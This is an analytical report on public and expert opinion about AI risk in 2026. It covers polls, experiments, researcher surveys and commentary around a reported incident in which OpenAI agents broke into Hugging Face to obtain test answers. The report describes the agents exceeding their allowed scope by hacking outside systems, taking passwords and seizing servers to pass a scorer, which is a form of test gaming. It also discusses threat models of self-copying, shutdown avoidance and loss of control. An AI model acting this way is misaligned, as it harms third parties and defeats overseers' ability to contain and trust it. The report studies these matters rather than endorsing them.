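The American election cannot fully explain public worry about AI either, because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain in the same month. It linked the question to that week's warnings about AI.

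An AI incident could also influence opinion indirectly. News reports about the September warnings often mentioned the Hugging Face breach, as The Straits Times did. The breach may have made the warnings easier to believe, and more people heard about the breach because of the warnings. A poll taken after both can't separate their effects.

### Experiments on AI failures

The closest experimental evidence on how reports of AI failures affect public opinion comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Participants read about a mistake in a public service, such as the allocation of benefits, and were told that either an AI system or a human official had made it. They then judged how likely another AI system, or another official, was to fail.

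Participants generalised more from the AI system's mistake than from the person's. The researchers attributed this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. A failure by one company's model may therefore damage the reputation of competitors' models, which gives the whole industry a reason to play an incident down. Generalising is reasonable for some failures. Models from different developers behaved similarly in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, for example, but it would be unfair to blame every chatbot for one company's faulty database.

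These studies measured what people thought immediately after reading, so they do not show how long the effect lasts. They were also about administrative errors rather than AI agents escaping a test.

Several other studies link perceived risk to support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems. It also cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) summarises research in which support tended to rise when people learned of specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination.

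Lundgren and Tallberg showed pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in seven countries. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first, and the preference was strongest among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable. Because the experiment randomised the proposals and not people's beliefs about risk, it does not show that a report of an AI failure would make someone consider AI riskier.

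A report of an AI failure could plausibly lead people to support regulation by raising their sense of risk. Longoni and her colleagues provide experimental evidence for something like the link between reports and perceived risk, but the evidence that perceived risk leads to support for regulation is mostly correlational. Hoes and Gilardi showed that alarming headlines can raise people's estimates of existential risk, but those headlines were mainly about what AI might do rather than what it had done.

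### Adding a dismissal or a correction

Reports of AI incidents usually draw the reply that the test was contrived or that the company profits from the alarm. None of the experiments above included such a reply, so the best available evidence comes from research on other topics.

The most relevant work on motives is by Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018). In two experiments, 439 students and 199 other adults read scientific claims, each followed by a criticism. Some criticisms attacked the evidence and others attacked the scientist. An attack on the scientist could lower belief in the claim about as much as an attack on the evidence, and an alleged conflict of interest lowered belief as much as alleged fraud.

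If the same holds for AI, a critic who says that OpenAI wants publicity could persuade as many readers as one who shows that OpenAI's account is wrong. But two experiments on scientific claims are weak evidence for this.

Psychologists have tested corrections far more often. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with about 6,500 participants and found that corrections reduced the influence of false information but did not, on average, remove it. Baum's example of the fire and the volatile chemicals belongs to this line of research.

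The finding applies to both false alarms and false reassurances. Some people who first read that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal test answers will probably go on believing it, even if they later read METR's different conclusion. Someone who accepted in July that the whole incident was a configuration mistake may keep that impression after reading that the agents recognised their attack was out of scope.

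### The Engagious dial tests

Only one of these sources, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), tested ordinary voters' reactions to the Hugging Face case. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how much they like a message as they hear it. Engagious, a research firm, ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, with one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

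In the first round, Engagious tested a message that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the breach, many were horrified, and risks that had sounded speculative now seemed plausible to them. Some mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

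The result makes sense, because a warning from somebody who sells AI invites suspicion, and an event at a named company is harder to dismiss. It would also help explain why YouGov saw no rise in July. If most people had not heard of the breach, it could have persuaded those who had and still had little effect on the national figures.

But the tests cannot show how persuasive the Hugging Face story was. Engagious does not report the number of participants or the scores for either round, and focus groups are usually small. No control group heard the second message without the story. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which tested much better, and openly acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive.

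Engagious does not name a client either. The document reads as advice to campaigners, since its main conclusion is that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". The firm also tested an optimistic script for the other side and reports that its arguments were weak, but a sceptic could reasonably question how much effort went into making them strong.

The message seems to have overstated the evidence of deception. Engagious describes the case as a model escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception". METR's report, published six days after the last group met, found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive people rather than an automated scorer. Participants also didn't hear from a critic who thought the breach was mainly a failure of containment, so the tests show how people react to only one side of the dispute.

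In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports and a way to shut systems down in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for compulsory incident reports without convincing people that AI could destroy humanity.

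### Fatigue and false alarms

Warnings can lose their effect after repeated false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornado warnings with casualties and found that more people died where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Casualty data are better evidence than an opinion poll because they record what happened when people had to decide whether to take shelter.

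A tornado warning proves right or wrong within the hour, but a warning that AI might kill everybody within ten years looks like a false alarm every day that it hasn't happened. YouGov's polls are consistent with some fatigue from such warnings. Concern that AI would end the human race fell by 10 points between the spring of 2023, when the warnings were new, and the end of 2024, a drop well outside the margin of error. But people had also spent those months using chatbots, mostly for everyday tasks such as writing emails, and may have found AI less frightening than they had expected. Concern later recovered, so any fatigue was temporary.

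Repeated incidents can also wear people out, even when every report is true. Birkland's definition requires a focusing event to be rare, and AI incidents are becoming more common. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident involving its models, and OpenAI, Meta and AISI had all reported cases. Newspaper editors may give a fifth break-in less space than the first, even though engineers would find it more worrying because it suggests a pattern. If companies report more openly, as many reformers want, the public could hear about more AI failures and pay less attention to each.

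### Whether people ranked AI higher as an issue

People can be concerned about AI without giving it priority over other issues. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC in September that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. But respondents could call as many aims important as they liked, and did not have to choose between AI and the price of food.

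When Cygnal's post-election survey did make voters choose, only 1 per cent named AI as the main reason for their vote. Even without an earlier poll for comparison, this means the summer's incidents and warnings cannot have raised that share by more than about a point. They could still have moved AI from a voter's twentieth concern to the fifth, but a question about the main reason for a vote would not show that.

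People can believe something terrible about the future and still vote on issues such as rent, particularly when no candidate offers a believable remedy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed to a survey in which more than half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and noted that Europe's green parties had not surged.

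An issue's importance to voters can also change abruptly. In a conversation for The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters. Another participant compared this with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, which changed nothing in most voters' lives, that decision changed what millions of people could legally do.

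## How AI experts respond to incidents and to each other

Most people who hear that AI agents have broken into another company rely on experts to explain what it means. Few experts dispute that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but experts disagree about whether the attack makes a later catastrophe more likely. They disagreed widely about that risk long before the attack.

### What researchers thought before the incidents

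AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, when the summer's incidents were still in the news. The researchers had answered in December 2024, 19 months before the attack, so the results were not a reaction to those incidents.

The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected people to survive but permanently lose control of their future would therefore count as expecting this outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that other respondents got either a variant about humans failing to control AI or one about the next 100 years.

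*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the main question was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The table compares the four rounds. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

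| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The risk figures for 2016 and 2022 come from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" long-run effects such as extinction (AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*). Between 2023 and 2024 the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose proportionally less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023 (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, already put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The median could therefore have doubled because a few researchers changed their answers.

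A quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more, a spread that is more informative than the median. Yet 72 per cent of the same researchers wanted more work on AI safety. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent can both think that too few people are working on it. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field cannot agree on anything, which is a fair description of the probabilities but less so of researchers' views on safety work.

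They agreed much less about how fast AI should develop. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. More of them worried about false information than about extinction. Some 83 per cent expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

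### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023 to take its survey, and about 10 per cent replied. Staff of frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's 2023 round for how it framed the extinction question and for its connections to effective altruism.

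A low response rate matters if worried people reply more often. Suppose only a third of the researchers invited thought the risk was at least 10 per cent. They would make up half of the replies if they were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, which could happen in a survey whose invitation mentioned "extinction".

The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few sceptics can have quit partway through. Her best evidence is that researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5 per cent, as everyone else. Activists are unlikely to have described themselves that way, so they probably did not produce the result.

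This check does not rule out every bias. Some researchers may have ignored the invitation because they find predictions about AI silly, and their views are unknown. Other surveys have had less alarming results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median 2 per cent chance of an outcome like extinction. In a more recent survey, over 4,000 AI researchers were asked to write in their main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. That question measures priorities rather than probabilities, so the result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures.

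Grace argues that the forecasts refute the reassuring idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, though she does not claim that they are reliable. The forecasts do refute that idea, but they are much weaker evidence that the true risk is near 10 per cent. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, and a 50 per cent chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. A 56-year gap between two such similar events suggests that many of the answers depend on the wording.

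### Several different 10 per cents

The figure of 10 per cent appears so often in news reports that it can look like a consensus.

| Who said 10% | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit |
| Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Experts surveyed for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards |

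The last of these figures comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, which mentions it alongside Hinton's. A single expensive computer failure could meet its definition without killing anybody, so an expert could accept that figure and still think extinction almost impossible. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk. He said only that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable.

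Experts also disagree about which dangers matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

### Surveys since July 2026

No survey as large as AI Impacts' has yet measured whether the agent incidents changed researchers' minds. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says almost four in ten wanted to slow down the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what may be the same survey, in which more than half favoured slowing or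 stopping.

In the Cybernews poll, 64 per cent of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 49 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and only 29 per cent expected it to be bad. The poll had 103 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Cybernews had not asked the same questions before July, so the poll cannot show whether opinions changed.

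### Experts and the public

Pew Research Center's 2025 study is the best comparison of American experts with other Americans. In the second half of 2024, Pew put many of the same questions to 5,410 adults and to 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences.

| Answer | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
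| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

Experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, yet about as keen on regulation. Their hope is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still see a 10 per cent chance that it ends in disaster. Seeing that risk would also be a reason to want regulation.

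The public also expects slower progress than experts do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public, and 2028 among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record in forecasting contests. Many Americans therefore seem to dislike AI without expecting it to become very powerful soon, while the worry at the frontier companies is that it will.

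### Why experts disagree after hearing each other out

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk would move closer together if they listened to each other at length. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read each other's arguments, debated them and made forecasts. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

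The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent by the end, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. If these 22 people are typical, no single incident is likely to unite the experts. The attack on Hugging Face does not settle the question about models copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, because the agents got into outside machines but were still running on OpenAI's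 own systems.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. Much of their disagreement was about how fast things could go wrong and about starting assumptions that can't be tested in eight weeks. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived so far. The worried participants thought that building something smarter than people was so unusual that this record was a poor guide.

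Severin Field considered a simpler explanation for the disagreement, that some experts are unfamiliar with the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means of achieving them, such as resources or protection from being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

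Learning about the concepts may make people worry. It is equally possible that worried people read more about them, or that sceptics heard the basic idea, found it weak and never learned its name. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against the first explanation, since its sceptics spent weeks considering the arguments and barely changed their views. However, most of them were forecasters rather than AI researchers, so AI researchers seeing the arguments for the first time might react differently.

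### Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed

In late summer 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Sanger and Volz say it deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. With that many signatures, the worry extends well beyond a few activists, but the share of the field that agrees is unknown because nobody counted the people who read the letter and declined to sign.

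Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic soon afterwards drew more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

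The most useful part of Coxon's warning is his first-hand account of what his colleagues said. He is only one of many forecasters on whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. Some better-known researchers supported him. Paul Christiano, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

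The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) linked fears of extinction to the attack on Hugging Face, as a case of AI agents breaking the law to pursue a goal that people had set. The attack is good evidence that this can happen, but extinction would require several more steps, and most of the scientific criticism concerned those steps.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* asked experts on both sides how software could kill eight billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a much smarter system might trick somebody into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, compared making such a virus to building a Lego model without instructions. He said the order, temperature and environment all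 have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin it.

Xing's objection is strong against anyone who thinks a clever design is enough, but weaker against Larsen, who assumes an AI far better than people at this sort of problem. They mainly disagree about whether anyone will soon build such an AI.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected more broadly that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction can't be tested. Although nobody can run an experiment on extinction, some of the steps towards it can be tested, including whether agents can keep themselves running outside their developer's control. A forecaster who names such steps in advance has largely answered her objection.

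### The September paper by Hinton, Bengio and others

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to connect the incidents with a larger danger. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They ask what would happen if AI took over the research that improves AI, so that each generation of systems built the next one faster.

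They argue that this depends mainly on *r*, the return to research effort. Better AI adds research labour, but new ideas become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the second effect outweighs the first and progress slows down. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and above 1 it speeds up. Estimates from past AI research range from about 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

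Chan and colleagues concede that these estimates rest on limited data. A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration, though they call the evidence on this mixed. They note that current systems still sometimes disobey instructions, misrepresent their work and fail at tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

The paper cites the Hugging Face attack only as an incident that "illustrates" the risk that AI systems get around containment and act outside their intended environment. It adds that more capable systems might form networks that survive on other people's computers and are hard to remove, and that losing control in this way could lead to extinction. It does not present the attack as evidence that either will happen. The attack also provides no information about *r*, so a reader could find it alarming and still doubt that an intelligence explosion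 is coming.

The paper is a useful model for writing about incidents because it separates what happened from what might happen. But anyone who thinks AI company employees exaggerate the danger may distrust it, since four of its authors list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft among their affiliations.

### LeCun's and Marcus's objections

Besides fearing regulatory capture, Yann LeCun doubts the warnings on scientific grounds. He has argued for years that language models learn to predict text without forming a good model of the physical world, and that they plan badly, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling machines much smarter than people. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can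 build safe objectives into AI and improve them over time, much as they made jet engines safer.

The events of 2026 count against part of LeCun's argument. Hundreds of agents planned and sustained an attack over several days, so harmful planning does not require human-level intelligence or a new kind of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. Neither fact disproves LeCun's main claim, that language models will not reach human-level intelligence in every domain.

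His point about domination fits the attack better. METR found agents looking for information about a test scorer, with no sign that they wanted power. But instrumental convergence does not require them to want it. The agents took passwords and control of servers because these were useful for passing the test. A system with a larger goal might take more for the same reason, though a single incident cannot show how far that tendency would go.

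Gary Marcus is also sceptical of language models, but he concludes that they should be regulated. He considers them unreliable because they make things up and often fail on problems unlike those in their training data. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause and asked a Senate committee for government oversight of AI. He may think the companies' talk of a slowdown is marketing, but he is not reassured about their products. His view of the technology is consistent with the attack on Hugging Face being dangerous but not a sign of approaching superintelligence. This position is lost when experts are counted only as for or against the warnings.

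### Whether experts divide by employer, field or party

Experts' views on some questions differ by employer. In Pew's study, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Working for a company may build trust, or people who distrust the companies may refuse to join them. The heads of frontier companies also expect human-level AI sooner than the median expert does, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

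Evidence of a similar divide over extinction is weaker. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, every group compared, including industry and academia, had a median estimate of the risk of at least 5 per cent. This supports Alexander's argument that the concern does not come only from people paid by AI companies.

Field of work may matter more. In the adversarial collaboration, the gap between AI specialists and general forecasters was very large, but the organisers had chosen the participants because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show how typical the gap is. Discipline alone doesn't predict an expert's view either. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's questionnaire to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors gave the highest estimates of the risk of catastrophe, at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence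 for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.

There is hardly any evidence on AI experts' politics. AI Impacts surveys researchers in many countries, so American party labels would mean little for a large part of its sample. Two people from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right, co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper with academics and company staff. This group did not see the subject as belonging to one side, but one paper cannot show that experts have avoided the partisan divide.

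### What experts say in public and in private

Coxon wrote that AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, they understate their worry in public, contrary to the charge that they exaggerate it as marketing. But he did not name the executives, so nobody can check this with them.

People inside the companies know that outsiders may distrust them. In 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that when marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own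 contacts, that safety teams are overrepresented, and that people with something to say were more likely to agree. Phuong spoke despite the suspicion, but the interviews would leave out anyone it had frightened off.

Academics may keep quiet for a different reason. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic recalls a meeting about the future of AI at which university researchers were averse to speculation. The paper attributes this to the field's memory of the AI winters. Baum had also suggested that the AI winters gave researchers a reason to play down grand predictions.

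Some commentators think the pressure to stay quiet is weakening. In *AI #189*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a "preference cascade", in which people who hid their views start to speak once they see others doing so. He also says opponents are trying to stop the cascade with personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists. The resignations and public statements that autumn fit his description, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that people had hidden nothing and changed their minds after the summer's incidents.

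Sceptics might also hold back for fear that colleagues will call them deniers. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10 per cent of the researchers who did not answer her survey stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure. All this evidence is anecdotal. Measuring the effect of the labels would require asking a random half of a group of researchers for their views anonymously and the other half under their own names. If the named group gave more moderate estimates, fear for their reputations would be the likely reason.
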